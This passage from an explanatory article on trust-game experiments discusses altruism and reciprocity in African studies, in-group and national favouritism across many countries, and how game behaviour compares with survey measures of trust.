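The researchers calculated how much each receiver would return out of altruism alone. A receiver who gave away 38 percent in the dictator game, the median, would want the sender to end up with 38 percent of the total. If the sender passes 6 of 10 rand, the sender has 4 left and the receiver gets 18. The receiver would then return 4.36 rand, or 24 percent of the tripled money, to bring the sender up to 8.36 of the 22 rand. Anything above that counts as reciprocity. If the sender passes only 2 rand, the sender still has 8 of the 14 rand in the game, which is already more than 38 percent, so this receiver would return nothing.

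By this calculation, 23 percent of receivers should have returned nothing, but only 3.5 percent did. On average, reciprocity accounted for 13 of the 38 percentage points returned. This is better evidence of reciprocity than the online versions of Cox's study produced, but it depends on the dictator game measuring altruism correctly. Givers in that game knew that their recipients were also giving money to somebody else, so the givers may have felt less need to be generous. If so, the calculation understates altruism and overstates reciprocity.

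The South African players came from communities covered by a survey of living standards, so the researchers could also relate these norms to how well households lived. *Trustworthiness and social capital in South Africa* (2011) reports that altruism had more robust effects on living standards than trustworthiness did.

Etang and colleagues avoided the problem of the missing multiplier by having senders play a dictator game in which the money they gave was tripled. Villagers gave 44 percent in this game, where they could get nothing back, and sent 69 percent in the trust game. Kindness could therefore account for 64 percent of the money sent, close to the 61 percent in Cox's 2004 study of Arizona students.

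Half the games in Cameroon paired people from the same village, and half paired people from two villages 10 kilometres apart. Senders passed 74 percent of their money to a fellow villager and 63 percent to someone from the other village, where the average player had only 0.3 friends or relatives. The researchers estimated that greater kindness to fellow villagers accounted for about a third of the gap. Receivers returned almost the same share in both cases. Familiarity cannot fully explain the high transfers, because senders passed more to people they probably did not know than American students usually pass to each other.

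### Poverty and fear of loss

The Cameroonian results do not fit well with the idea that poor people send less because they can less afford to lose the money. The villagers' income averaged about $1,500 a year, and richer villagers did not send more. Etang and colleagues estimated that someone with twice the average income would have sent about the same amount, with a margin of error of about 12 percent. Income did not predict transfers in South Africa either.

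In Nairobi, women earned about $35 a month and men about $55. Women sent 27 percent and men 34 percent. But men sent 25 percent to other men and 41 percent to women, so the gap between the sexes depended on the partner's sex as well as the sender's income.

To test attitudes to risk, Etang and colleagues let senders bet any part of another 800 francs on the roll of a die. A one lost the stake, a two returned half of it and a three returned it all. A four paid 1.5 times the stake, a five paid double and a six paid triple. Betting was risky, but the average payout was 1.33 times the stake. Villagers bet 65 percent of their money, which does not suggest extreme caution, and the size of the bet did not predict how much they sent. The estimates imply that someone who bet everything sent about 4 percent more than someone who bet half, with a margin of error of about 9 percent.

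This conflicts with Schechter's finding in Paraguay, but Schechter's players always bet first, and nobody in Cameroon did.

*The Development of Trust and Social Capital in Rural Uganda* (2005) tested the fear of loss more directly by offering players insurance in case the other person did not repay their trust. Most players took the insurance, but it did not make them trust more. Trust was higher in the richer of the two villages, but the effect of wealth disappeared once the researchers controlled for membership of associations and women's education.

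Poverty could still matter for the comparison between continents, because all these tests compare poor people with slightly less poor people. But if it were the main influence, we would not expect the Cameroonian villagers to have sent more than American students, as they did.

### Expecting little back

Senders may also hold back because they expect receivers to keep the money. In Cameroon, people who expected a larger share back sent more. In Nairobi, senders expected on average to get back 98 percent of what they sent, which is almost exactly what receivers returned. A sender who expects no profit would have a reason to send money only out of kindness or a sense of obligation.

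Barr did not ask senders what they expected, but used the behaviour of each village's receivers as a substitute. People who know their neighbours should send more where receivers are more trustworthy. If they dislike risk, they should send less where receivers vary more. The estimated equation was

average amount sent = 8.34 + 1.92m − 2.47v,

where m is the average ratio of the amount returned to the amount sent, and v is the variance of that ratio within the village. Suppose receivers in one village return what the sender passed, and those in another return twice as much. If the variance is the same, senders in the second village pass 1.92 Zimbabwean dollars more, or about 10 percent of their endowment of 20.

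Both effects go in the predicted direction, but together they explain only 18 percent of the differences between villages. The true relation may be stronger, because an average of six pairs per village gives only a rough idea of how trustworthy its people are.

However, low returns cannot easily explain why Zimbabwean senders passed so little on average. Receivers returned 1.28 times what senders had passed, compared with 0.89 times in the 1995 experiment. Zimbabwean senders would have made a good profit by passing more, yet they passed less than the Minnesota students. They may have been too pessimistic about returns, or put off by how much returns varied among receivers.

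### Paying back exactly what was sent

Greig and Bohnet propose that people in some poor communities follow a norm of "balanced reciprocity", under which they repay what they received and no more. In the Nairobi slum, 87 percent of participants had never borrowed from a bank, a microcredit institution or a moneylender. Many relied on loans and gifts from people they knew, and expecting exact repayment makes sense for a neighbour's loan. In a trust game, the same norm leaves the receiver with the entire gain, so a selfish sender gains nothing by sending money.

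Receivers in Nairobi most often returned exactly what the sender had passed, and most senders expected this. Greig and Bohnet contrast this pattern with "conditional reciprocity", in which receivers return a larger share when the sender passes more. They suggest that conditional reciprocity is typical of rich countries and produces more trust.

Doubling the transfer makes the Nairobi result ambiguous. If the sender transfers 20 shillings, the receiver gets 40, and returning 20 both repays the sender and splits the money evenly. A receiver whose rule is to split the money equally therefore looks the same as one whose rule is to repay a loan. Tripling separates the two rules, since repaying the sender takes a third of the money and an even split takes half.

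Experiments that tripled the money sent had differing results. In South Africa, 38 percent of receivers returned exactly a third, which repaid the amount sent, while 42 percent returned more and 20 percent less. In Cameroon, many receivers returned exactly half, and nobody returned less than a third. Cameroonian receivers also returned a larger share of larger transfers, a pattern Greig and Bohnet associate with rich countries. Exact repayment was also one of the two most common choices among Csukás and colleagues' students in Greece, Hungary, Brazil and Russia, so it is not peculiar to Africa.

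Even in Nairobi, receivers did not apply the norm uniformly. On average, they returned 116 percent of what female senders had passed and 75 percent of what male senders had passed. Greig and Bohnet suggest that receivers saw women as needier, which is plausible because the women earned less and supported more children, but they cannot rule out that receivers simply preferred women. Receivers also returned a smaller percentage of larger transfers, about 14 points less for every extra 10 shillings sent, whereas a strict rule of exact repayment would keep the percentage constant.

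Balanced exchange may explain why Nairobi's senders passed so little. It does not explain low sending in Zimbabwe, where repayment was profitable on average.

### An unfamiliar task

Exchanging money anonymously with a stranger while a visitor triples it is odd for anyone, but people with little schooling may find it harder to see how they could gain by sending any. In Cameroon, people with a primary school certificate sent about 50% more than others, and in South Africa each extra year of education was associated with sending one percentage point more.

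Misunderstanding the game is only one possible reason why educated Cameroonians sent more. They also gave more in the tripled dictator game, where there was no repayment to work out, and the effect of education on trust game transfers shrank when Etang and colleagues controlled for those gifts. Carter and Castillo measured how badly people misunderstood the task. Those who made larger mistakes gave more in the dictator game and returned more as receivers. They also sent slightly more, but this effect was not statistically significant.

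Confusion also does not necessarily lower the average transfer. A sender in Zimbabwe who picked one of the five possible transfers at random would pass half on average, more than people there actually passed. Barr excluded players who failed the oral test, so serious confusion is unlikely to explain the Zimbabwean result.

Some villagers may have found the game familiar. In Cameroon, 45 percent of the players belonged to rotating savings associations, whose members regularly pay into a common pot and take turns receiving it. Those who collect early could stop paying, so the others have to trust them. Members sent about a third more than non-members in the game. But long-standing members did not send more than recent ones, which suggests that members sent more because trusting people join such groups, more than because membership makes people trusting.

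### Resettlement and the slave trade

Zimbabwe's average was low, but there was a large difference between traditional and resettled villages. In the six traditional villages, nearly everyone was related by blood or marriage. The other 18 came from a resettlement programme in the early 1980s. Households applied individually, and the authorities assigned them to villages without regard to where their relatives lived. Senders passed on 52 percent of their money in the traditional villages, the same share as the Minnesota students of 1995, and 40 percent in the resettled ones.

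*Familiarity and trust* (Barr 1999), an early account of the experiment, argued that resettled villagers sent less because they knew each other less well and found it harder to predict what others would do. The 2001 version found that they sent less even when receivers were equally trustworthy and equally varied. The published article, *Trust and expected trustworthiness* (Barr 2003), concluded that motives other than expectations must also be at work and must differ between the two kinds of village. People surrounded by relatives may feel more generous or more obliged to send, but the experiment cannot show this because it did not include a dictator game. With only six traditional villages, one or two unusual communities could also account for much of the difference.

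The slave trade may also have affected trust across Africa. In *The Slave Trade and the Origins of Mistrust in Africa*, Nunn and Wantchekon (2011) argue that more than 400 years of slave trading made it dangerous to trust even people close to home. In the 1840s a missionary, Sigismund Koelle, recorded how 144 former slaves in Sierra Leone had been enslaved. Just over 40 percent had been kidnapped, and relatives or friends had sold almost 20 percent. Parents who had learned to be wary could have passed that attitude on to their children long after the trade ended.

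Nunn and Wantchekon combined answers from the 2005 Afrobarometer, an opinion survey in African countries, with estimates of how many people slave traders had taken from each ethnic group. People from the most heavily raided groups reported less trust in relatives, neighbours, members of their own ethnic group and local government.

Slave traders might have taken more people from groups that were already less trusting, so the researchers used each group's distance from the coast to predict how many people it had lost. Groups near the sea lost more, and a group's level of trust could not have determined where the coast was. The results were similar, but the method is valid only if distance from the coast affects trust solely through the slave trade. To check this assumption, the researchers looked at Asia and Europe, where there was no comparable trade, and found no significant relation between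 trust and distance from the coast.

They also asked whether the slave trade left people with mistrustful values or with institutions that make cheating easier. People who move keep their values but leave local institutions behind, so the researchers compared the number of slaves taken from a person's ethnic group with the number taken from the place where that person lives. Both mattered, but the effect of ancestry was at least twice as large, which points mainly to inherited values.

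The slave trade study measured trust through interviews, without a trust game, and reported trust may not predict how much someone sends. Danielson and Holm (2003), in *Tropic Trust versus Nordic Trust*, ran the game with undergraduates in Tanzania and Sweden and asked them standard survey questions about trust. The answers had a plausible relation to behaviour in Sweden but not in Tanzania. The slave trade study also compares ethnic groups within Africa. Even if its results applied to the game, they would help explain why African communities differ from one another more directly than why Africans on average send less than North Americans.

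## Do people trust their own group or nation more than others?

The receiver always came from the sender's village in the Zimbabwe study and from the sender's country in the six-country online study. In laboratory experiments, senders often know only that the receiver is in another room. Experiments like these measure how much people trust whoever they imagine an unnamed partner to be. In other experiments, researchers reveal the partner's ethnic group or nationality and measure how the transfer changes.

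It makes little sense to ask which of two countries is more trusting overall when the answer depends on who receives the money. Suppose senders in one country pass 60 percent of their money to compatriots and 40 percent to foreigners, while senders in another pass 45 percent to either. Senders in the first country trust compatriots more than senders in the second do, but they trust foreigners less.

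### Ethnic names in Israel

In *Discrimination In A Segmented Society* (2001), Fershtman and Gneezy used names to signal whether a Jewish Israeli receiver was of Eastern (Sephardic) or Western (Ashkenazic) origin. Their 1998 working paper, *Trust and Discrimination in a Segmented Society*, reported that senders passed significantly less to receivers of Eastern origin. The published article adds that the mistrust was directed at Eastern men and calls the discrimination "an entirely male phenomenon".

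Senders might pass less to Eastern men because they expect less back, or because they dislike them and don't want them to have the money. To separate these motives, Fershtman and Gneezy also ran a dictator game, in which the recipient can't send money back. From the results, they concluded that senders passed less because of ethnic stereotypes, not a "taste for discrimination". They also describe the stereotypes as mistaken, so Eastern men were more trustworthy than senders had expected.

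A little algebra shows how the comparison works. Let r be the share of the tripled money that a sender expects back, and let a be how much the sender values a dollar for the receiver compared with a dollar of his or her own. Passing a dollar is then worth

(3r − 1) + 3a(1 − r).

The first part is the sender's expected profit, and the second is the value the sender puts on what the receiver keeps. In an ordinary dictator game, giving a dollar is worth a − 1, which does not depend on r. If people give both groups the same amount as dictators but trust one group less, the natural conclusion is that a is the same for both groups but r differs.

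However, this test could miss a mild dislike. A sender who expects 30 percent back from everybody expects to lose 10 cents on each dollar passed, while the receiver keeps $2.10. Passing the dollar is worthwhile if the sender values the receiver's money at a tenth of his or her own, since the $2.10 is then worth 21 cents to the sender, but not if the sender puts no value on the receiver's money. A sender who felt the first way about one group and the second way about another would pass everything to the first group and nothing to the second, while expecting the same return from both. In the dictator game, the same person would give nothing to either group. Real dictators often give something, so the test can detect more than this example suggests, but equal gifts rule out a strong dislike better than a weak one.

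The trust game can also provoke reactions that have no equivalent in a dictator game. Senders might mind more if an outsider cheated them, or might feel less obliged to avoid insulting an outsider by refusing to trust them. Either would reduce transfers to the other group even if senders thought both groups equally honest.

Fershtman and Gneezy's third game, the ultimatum game, gives their explanation some support. There, another stereotype reversed the discrimination, possibly because proposers thought Eastern men were more likely to reject a low offer and so offered them more. A general dislike of Eastern men would not produce that reversal.

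*Are All Types of Discrimination Created Equal?* (Feldman, Kricheli-Katz and Porat, 2026) applies the same approach to more groups. A large random sample of Jewish Israelis played four games with partners who were women, Arabs, ultra-Orthodox Jews or Mizrahi Jews (another term for Jews of Eastern origin). The dictator game measured negative feelings and fairness, the trust game measured mistrust, and a separate game measured beliefs about competence. The researchers can therefore check whether, for example, people mistrust one group but think another incompetent.

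### Compatriots, foreigners and strangers in 17 countries

Nationality is easier than ethnicity to compare around the world, since everybody can be paired with a compatriot or a foreigner. In *Parochial trust and cooperation across 17 societies*, Romano, Balliet and colleagues (2017) had over 3,000 people play several trust games as sender or receiver. The partner came from the player's own country, another country, or a country the researchers did not name. The researchers also varied whether the player's reputation was at stake.

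People trusted and repaid compatriots more than foreigners, and men favoured compatriots more strongly than women did. People who generally cared more about others' earnings cooperated more with both compatriots and foreigners.

The researchers varied reputation to test two competing theories of why people favour their own group. One, called bounded generalised reciprocity, is that people cooperate to keep a good name within their group, since its members may help them later, and have no such reason to impress outsiders. *Unbounded indirect reciprocity* (2017) proposes instead that people also benefit from a good name among outsiders if they will meet members of that outside group again. The 17-country results fit the second theory better, because concern for reputation increased trust and cooperation across societies, and the researchers describe its role as decisive.

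They found no support for three theories about why favouritism should be stronger in some countries:

- **Material security.** People rely more on their own group where institutions do not protect them.
- **Pathogen stress.** People avoid outsiders more where infectious disease is common, because outsiders may carry unfamiliar infections.
- **Religiosity.** The major world religions encourage cooperation beyond the group, so favouritism should vary with how religious a country is.

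These ideas were already well known. *Economic and evolutionary hypotheses for cross-population variation in parochialism* (Hruschka and Henrich, 2013) reviews them and the difficulty of testing them against each other. With only seventeen countries, a simple correlation between favouritism and, say, disease would have to reach about 0.48 to be statistically significant, so a moderate relation could easily go undetected.

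### Did people favour compatriots or avoid the unknown?

In *Giving decision-makers nondiagnostic person information promotes trust within and across nations* (2018), the psychologist Carsten De Dreu disputes that the experiment was about groups. The 2017 article compared trust in compatriots with trust in foreigners and unidentified partners combined, then trust in foreigners with trust in unidentified partners, and found both differences significant. De Dreu points out that together these results imply people trusted unidentified partners least, which theories of group loyalty do not predict.

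Two invented sets of averages show why this matters:

| Average sent to | Favouritism | No favouritism |
|---|---|---|
| Compatriots | 6.0 | 5.5 |
| Foreigners | 5.0 | 5.5 |
| Unidentified partners | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Compatriots minus the other two combined | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| Foreigners minus unidentified partners | 1.0 | 1.5 |

Both comparisons come out positive in both columns, although senders in the second column treat compatriots and foreigners identically.

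De Dreu thinks the second column is closer to the truth. On his account, people who know nothing about a partner feel they have no basis for judging that person, so they send less. Any detail, even one that reveals nothing about honesty, helps them see the partner as an individual. But showing whether people favoured compatriots or treated compatriots and foreigners equally requires comparing transfers to each group directly, which neither of the two comparisons does. Researchers could also test his explanation by telling some senders only the receiver's month of birth. If he is right, that should raise transfers too.

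De Dreu's objection doesn't affect the Israeli experiment, where senders always knew the other player's name. He also accepts that people often favour their own group. *In-group favoritism in cooperation* (2014), a meta-analysis he co-wrote, found a small to medium effect across many experiments.

### A larger test in 42 countries

Romano, Sutter and colleagues (2021), in *National parochialism is ubiquitous across 42 nations around the world*, repeated the three-partner design with 18,411 people, but replaced the trust game with a prisoner's dilemma. Two players each had 10 units and chose at the same time how many to give the other, who received double. Everybody made 12 decisions with different partners. In half of them, players knew that the researchers would publish their choices online under a pseudonym.

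The units were hypothetical money except in Brazil, India and Poland, where the researchers paid a randomly chosen group. They found that payment made almost no difference to favouritism.

Players gave about 0.29 units more to compatriots than to the other partners, or 3 percent of their endowment. Favouritism was significant in 39 of the 42 countries and positive in the other three. The table gives some examples, measuring favouritism in standard deviations:

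| | Average share given, all partners | Own-nation favouritism (d) |
|---|---|---|
| Venezuela | 47% | 0.44 |
| Canada | 45% | 0.40 |
| China | 36% | 0.38 |
| United States | 48% | 0.23 |
| Germany | 40% | 0.20 |
| Japan | 34% | 0.16 |
| Peru | 44% | 0.05 |
| All 42 countries | 41% | 0.22 |

Generosity and favouritism are different. Peruvians and Venezuelans gave similar amounts overall, but Venezuelans favoured compatriots the most and Peruvians the least. How countries rank by the amount given also depends on the game. Germans gave less than Americans in this game, although they had sent the most in the six-country trust game.

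Romano and colleagues emphasise that favouritism varied little between countries. By their figures, nationality explains only about 1 percent of the variation between individuals. But the countries do seem to differ. With about 390 people in most of them, chance alone would give the 42 values of d a standard deviation of roughly 0.05, and the actual figure is 0.09. The differences involve little money, but they are large relative to the average effect, which is also small.

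None of the theories tested explains those differences. Favouritism was unrelated to the rule of law, government effectiveness, kinship norms, religiosity, disease or how easily people form new relationships. This is stronger evidence than the earlier null result, since a correlation of about 0.30 would be statistically significant with 42 countries. Making people's choices public led them to give more to every kind of partner but did not increase their favouritism towards compatriots. This result fits poorly with the theory that people favour their own group to protect their reputation within it.

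However, the main measure again combines foreigners with unidentified partners, so De Dreu's objection applies to it as well.

*Cross-national willingness to share* (Clemens and colleagues, November 2025) avoids this problem by naming every partner's country. In the study, 6,182 people from 25 countries divided 150 "Talers" between themselves and somebody from each country, and the researchers paid out one decision in local currency. Almost 90 percent of participants shared more with compatriots than with foreigners. That figure includes people with only a tiny preference, and seeing 25 countries in turn may have encouraged participants to distinguish between them. The result is still good evidence that most people distinguish compatriots from foreigners, and not just known partners from unknown ones.

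People gave more to foreigners from culturally similar nations and less to those from nations that had a past or present conflict with their own. They were most generous to Ghanaians and Kenyans and least generous to Americans and Chinese. People from wealthy countries also gave more to those from poorer ones. In a trust game between countries, a large transfer to a Kenyan might therefore reflect a wish to help as much as an expectation of repayment.

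People occasionally favour foreigners over compatriots. *Study: Israelis trust foreigners more* (Ynetnews) describes a trust game in which Israelis sent significantly more to Germans and Americans than to other Israelis. They sent Germans an average of 65 of their 100 shekels. The article suggests that the Israelis wanted to seem more generous.

### Favouring a group or expecting more from it

People may send more to a compatriot because they want compatriots to have the money or because they expect compatriots to return more. Someone with only the second motive would send just as much to foreigners after learning that they were equally trustworthy.

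Nobody in the sharing study could repay anything, so it shows that the first motive exists, but not how much that motive contributes to transfers in a trust game.

In the 42-country study, players expected more cooperation from compatriots, and those expectations were related to favouritism. The estimated effect through expectations was 0.06 units, about a fifth of the total. But the study used a prisoner's dilemma, which is a poor guide to the role of expectations in the trust game. A player who gives x and receives a gift of y from the partner, before doubling, ends up with 10 − x + 2y. Each unit given lowers the player's payoff by one unit, whatever the partner does. Unlike in the trust game, a higher expectation therefore cannot make giving more profitable, only make people more willing to do their part. The researchers also asked for expectations after each decision, when players might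 have been justifying what they had just done.

The receiver's choice in the trust game is more revealing than the sender's because the receiver moves last. According to De Dreu, the 17-country study found the same two differences in trustworthiness as in trust. If receivers do return more to compatriots after the same transfer, they cannot be doing so because they expect repayment.

If receivers favour compatriots, a selfish sender who knows this should send more to compatriots. That would make it harder to tell whether a sender who does so favours compatriots or only expects them to return more.

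*Identity and Institutions as Foundations of Ingroup Favoritism* (2023) examines the trust, trustworthiness and expectations of 3,236 people in 17 societies. People who identified more strongly with their nation favoured compatriots more. So did people who considered their national institutions trustworthy and benevolent, the opposite of what the material security theory predicts. Perhaps people who think well of their courts and government expect compatriots, but not foreigners, to behave well too. But these are correlations between individuals, and national pride could lead people to praise both their institutions and their compatriots.

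Expectations about other groups may be wrong, as they were in Fershtman and Gneezy's experiment. *In Wrong Anticipation* (Goerg, Hennig-Schmidt and colleagues, 2016) reports an experiment in which 400 students in Germany, Israel and Palestine played a similar game across borders. Some of their beliefs about foreigners' behaviour were accurate and others were not.

Grimalda, Murtin and colleagues (2026) studied whether the COVID-19 pandemic had made Americans favour their own ethnic group more. They measured transfers and expectations separately in two nationally representative samples of about 1,100 Americans each, one from 2017 and one from 2020. Participants played trust games with partners identified as non-Hispanic White, African American or Hispanic. In 2017 they sent, on average, about 18 cents more of their $10 to partners from their own group than to other partners. In 2020 the difference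 was about 10 cents, which was not a significant change.

African Americans' favouritism in sending stayed roughly stable between the two years, but they came to expect relatively less back from White partners. If expectations alone determined transfers, the gap in sending should have widened too. It grew slightly with White partners, but not significantly. The second sample also followed the murder of George Floyd and the protests of 2020, so those events, as well as the pandemic, could have changed expectations.

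### Who is the unnamed partner?

A sender who knows nothing about the receiver has to imagine who that person is. If senders in different countries imagine different kinds of people, they can send different amounts even if they would all treat a given receiver the same way once they knew who it was.

Suppose that in two countries people send 60 percent of their money to a partner from their own group and 40 percent to a partner from another group. In the first country, players think an unnamed partner has a 90 percent chance of belonging to their own group, so they send an average of 58 percent. In the second, which has several groups of similar size, they think the chance is 40 percent, so they send an average of 48 percent. A standard trust game would show a 10-point gap in trust between the two countries.

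Fershtman and Gneezy found in a later study that societies differ in how people treat anonymous partners. In Belgium, Flemish people and Walloons treated an anonymous person like a member of their own group and discriminated against the other group. In Israel, ultra-Orthodox Jews favoured their own group and treated an anonymous person like a secular person. An experiment with anonymous partners would therefore show how Belgians treat members of their own group, but how ultra-Orthodox Israelis treat outsiders.

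The size of the error depends on how much a partner's group affects what people send. The American gap of 10 to 18 cents is at most 2 percent of the endowment, so it could explain little of a 10-point difference between countries. Cameroonian villagers sent 11 points more to fellow villagers than to people from another village, which would be enough to produce a difference that large. If De Dreu is right, people may send less to an anonymous partner than to either an insider or an outsider, so the average of the insider and outsider amounts would not predict what they send.

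Aassve (2021), in *Was Banfield right*, compares regions of Italy using a trust game in which players were not told where in the country their partners came from. Aassve argues that this captures universal rather than parochial preferences. Withholding the region does prevent players from responding to it, but a Sicilian and a Milanese may still picture different people when they hear "another participant". To find out, the researchers would need to ask them whom they had in mind.

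## Do national results agree with surveys of trust?

Pollsters were comparing trust between countries well before economists did so with trust games. The standard survey question has people choose between saying that "most people can be trusted" and that one "can't be too careful" in dealing with others. The World Values Survey, which polls people in dozens of countries, has included the question since 1981. Each respondent has to imagine who "most people" are, much as a sender in the trust game has to imagine an unnamed partner.

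In Pew Research Center's *Where most people trust others and where they don't around the world* (2025), 83 percent of Swedes, 55 percent of Americans and 14 percent of Turks said that most people can be trusted. The median was 59 percent across 16 high-income countries and 27 percent across nine middle-income ones. Large majorities in Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa said that most people can't be trusted. These African responses fit Johnson and Mislin's finding that Africans send less than North Americans in the trust game, but they don't fit the high transfers in Cameroon.

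Some of the gap between richer and poorer countries may come from how Pew Research Center collected the answers. It interviewed people face to face in all nine middle-income countries but in only one high-income country, Israel, and people may answer differently in person than by phone. The wording also matters, because Pew's alternative answer is that most people "can't be trusted", with no mention of being careful. Someone can easily think that most people are honest and that it is still wise to be careful. The figures can also change quickly, although researchers often treat trust as a lasting feature of a culture. In Indonesia, the share who trust most people rose from 41 to 53 percent in a year.

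### Why check the answers with a game?

By the late 1990s, economists were using survey answers about trust to explain why some countries do better than others. Stephen Knack and Philip Keefer found that a country one standard deviation higher in survey trust had economic growth more than half a standard deviation higher. The political scientist Robert Putnam used the same survey question to argue that Americans were becoming less trusting, but regretted that he had found no measure of trusting behaviour to compare with the answers.

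In *Measuring Trust*, Glaeser, Laibson and colleagues (2000) considered the survey question about trust vague and hard to interpret. Two people may answer it differently because they disagree about how honest others are, picture different people, mean different things by trust, or differ in their ability to get others to behave well. In a trust game, everybody faces the same decision, and a wrong guess costs money.

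Transfers in the game reflect kindness, caution and a sense of obligation as well as trust. If the game and the survey disagree, that therefore does not show which one measures trust wrongly, although most of the early studies assumed it was the survey.

### Harvard students and German households

Glaeser and colleagues gave Harvard undergraduates a long questionnaire and had them play a trust game three to four weeks later. Fehr, Fischbacher and colleagues (2003), in *A Nation-Wide Laboratory*, added a similar game to interviews with a representative sample of German adults. Interviewers visited people at home and collected their decisions in sealed envelopes.

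| | Harvard | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Players | 96 pairs of students | 429 adults |
| Partner | somebody the player had met | anonymous |
| Sender's money | $15 | €10 |
| Receiver's own money | none | €10 |
| Multiplier on the way out | 2 | 2 |
| Multiplier on the way back | none | 2 |
| Trusting answers and amount sent | no significant relation | correlation of 0.14 |
| Trusting answers and amount returned | correlation of 0.34 | no significant relation |
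| Past trusting behaviour and amount sent | correlation of 0.22 | correlation of 0.29 |

At Harvard, students who said that most people can be trusted sent only 22 cents more than the others. But an index of their answers to three such questions predicted how much they returned as receivers. Glaeser and colleagues concluded that the survey question is a better measure of trustworthiness than of trust. One possible reason is that people judge others by themselves, so honest people expect others to be honest.

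The German results look like the exact reverse, since trusting answers predicted sending but not returning. However, the OECD's report on its own trust experiments says that the German study found no relation between these answers and either decision. In both studies, past behaviour predicted sending better than opinions did. The researchers measured past behaviour by asking how often people lend money or possessions to friends and how often they leave their door unlocked.

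The Harvard and German results on sending disagree less than they appear to. The Harvard estimate of 22 cents has a margin of error of about $2 either way, which corresponds to correlations from roughly −0.2 to 0.24. That range includes the German figure of 0.14. The amounts sent at Harvard also varied little, because 71 percent of senders passed all $15. Glaeser and colleagues had tried to avoid this by doubling the money instead of tripling it, since they expected students who had met their partners to be generous.

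The disagreement about returning money is harder to attribute to chance, but the receivers faced different decisions. Half of the Harvard pairs played a version in which the receiver could promise beforehand to return at least what the sender passed, and nearly all of those receivers did. For them, returning money could mean keeping a promise to an acquaintance. In Germany, it meant giving up one euro so that a stranger received two, which appeals to anyone who wants a larger combined payoff.

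The two teams also asked different questions. Fehr and colleagues combined three statements, one of which was about being careful with strangers, instead of using the standard question with its two possible answers. People could agree or disagree with each statement to varying degrees.

### Trust in whom?

That mention of strangers may matter. Glaeser's team tried twelve measures of trusting attitudes, and only the two about strangers predicted how much students sent. Students who disagreed that "you can't trust strangers anymore" sent $2.21 more than those who agreed. One or two of twelve measures might predict sending by chance, but these two did so only when the partners did not already know each other, as they should if they measure trust in strangers.

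Jürgen Schupp, who also worked on the German study, reports a similar result in a later discussion paper. Sending was not significantly related to trust in institutions or in people the sender knew, and he concludes that the game measures trust in strangers specifically.

Etang, Fielding and Knowles, in *Are Survey measures of Trust Correlated with Experimental Trust?*, report that most studies they reviewed found no relation between answers to the standard survey question and the amount players sent. They think the main reason is probably that the question is about "most people", while players usually faced fellow students, members of the same congregation or people from the same village, whom they might reasonably trust more or less. So in Cameroon they asked villagers how far they trusted people from their own village and from the neighbouring one, and whether they would lend a bicycle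 to somebody from each. Several of these answers were correlated with what the villagers sent, which supports the explanation, although with so many questions some correlations were more likely to arise by chance.

A simpler reason to expect weak relations is that one decision in one game measures a person only roughly. In a second experiment, the Harvard students stated how much money they would accept instead of having an experimenter drop an envelope, addressed to them and containing $10, in a public place. A student who expects passers-by to post the envelope should ask for more. These valuations correlated at only 0.16 with the amount sent in the trust game. If two measures of trusting behaviour are so weakly correlated, a survey answer could hardly correlate strongly with both.

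### Large representative samples

In the OECD's Trustlab project, small samples cannot be the explanation. *Trust and its determinants* (Murtin, Fleischer and colleagues, 2018) reports online experiments with representative samples in France, Germany, Italy, South Korea, Slovenia and the United States. Senders had 10 euros or the equivalent, and the experimenters tripled the amount sent. Participants also rated their trust in other people from 0 to 10, answering either the standard question or a version that doesn't mention being careful.

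Senders passed 6.31 on average. The average rating was 5.44 on the standard question and 6.43 on the other version, so leaving out the warning seems to raise trust by about a point, though the two averages cover different sets of countries. The countries came out in this order, from most to least trusting:

| | Amount sent | Survey rating |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | South Korea | Germany |
| 2 | Germany | United States |
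| 3 | Slovenia | South Korea |
| 4 | France | Slovenia |
| 5 | United States | Italy |
| 6 | Italy | France |

The two rankings have a correlation of 0.43, which means very little with six countries. Murtin and colleagues warn that the countries' margins of error largely overlap. The protocol also differed between countries. French and Korean participants played one role each and answered only the standard survey question, which produces lower ratings. Everybody else played both roles, which Burks and colleagues found to reduce sending. Both differences would make the French and Koreans look more trusting in the game than in the survey, and in the table both do. The other four countries are in the same order on both measures, except that Slovenia and the United States swap places.

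*The determinants of trust*, the online study of six countries in which Germans sent the most, used much the same design. Game and survey were significantly correlated. With 7,236 people, however, a correlation of just 0.02 would be significant, so the size matters more than the significance. (The study shares four authors and three countries with the Trustlab paper, so the two are not independent.)

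Among about 4,100 Trustlab participants in Germany, Italy, Slovenia and the United States, those who sent one standard deviation more than average rated their trust in others 0.12 points higher, after controlling for country and personal background. This relation was not significant at the usual levels. Ratings seem to have had a standard deviation of about 2 points, judging by other figures in the same analysis, so the correlation is roughly 0.06 and sending accounts for less than half a percent of the variation in survey answers. The relation also varied by country. It was weak or absent in France and the United States, and stronger elsewhere.

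Random changes in people's choices cannot explain a correlation as low as 0.06. Among the Spaniards who played the trust game twice, the correlation between their first and second choices was at least 0.41. A measure that unstable can have a correlation of at most √0.41, or 0.64, with anything else. Correcting for this raises 0.06 only to about 0.09. The survey answers are unstable too, but Schupp found that people gave similar answers six weeks apart, so a further correction would not change much.

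### What each measure picks up

If the two measures have so little in common, they must reflect different things. Murtin and colleagues compared both with people's behaviour in other games. In one of these, four people could contribute to a common project, and the experimenters multiplied the contributions by 1.6 and divided the result equally among them. For each euro someone contributed, the group received 1.60 euros, but the contributor got back only 40 cents.

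The table shows how much each measure changes when one factor is a standard deviation higher and the others stay the same. The unit is standard deviations. (The survey column converts the published figures, using the spread of 2 points.)

| Factor | Amount sent | Survey rating |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution to the common project | 0.30 | 0.01 |
| Own share returned as receiver | 0.21 | 0.01 |
| Gift in the dictator game | 0.14 | 0.11 |
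| Amount expected back | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Willingness to take risks | 0.02 | −0.01 |

People who send a lot in the game also tend to contribute and repay a lot. People who give trusting answers to the survey question tend to expect more back and give more away, but they are hardly more cooperative than others. The researchers conclude that the survey question mostly captures altruism and beliefs about others, while the game also captures a willingness to cooperate.

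The contrast is probably somewhat exaggerated. All the games ask people to divide about 10 euros, and a person who likes to choose half, or everything, may do so each time. A third of senders passed exactly 5 and another third passed all 10, whereas survey ratings had a single peak between 6 and 7. Such habits would make people's choices correlate across the games but not with their survey answers. Expectations may also look weak because the researchers measured them with only one question, how much a receiver would return after a transfer of 5, but measured each person's own trustworthiness with eleven decisions.

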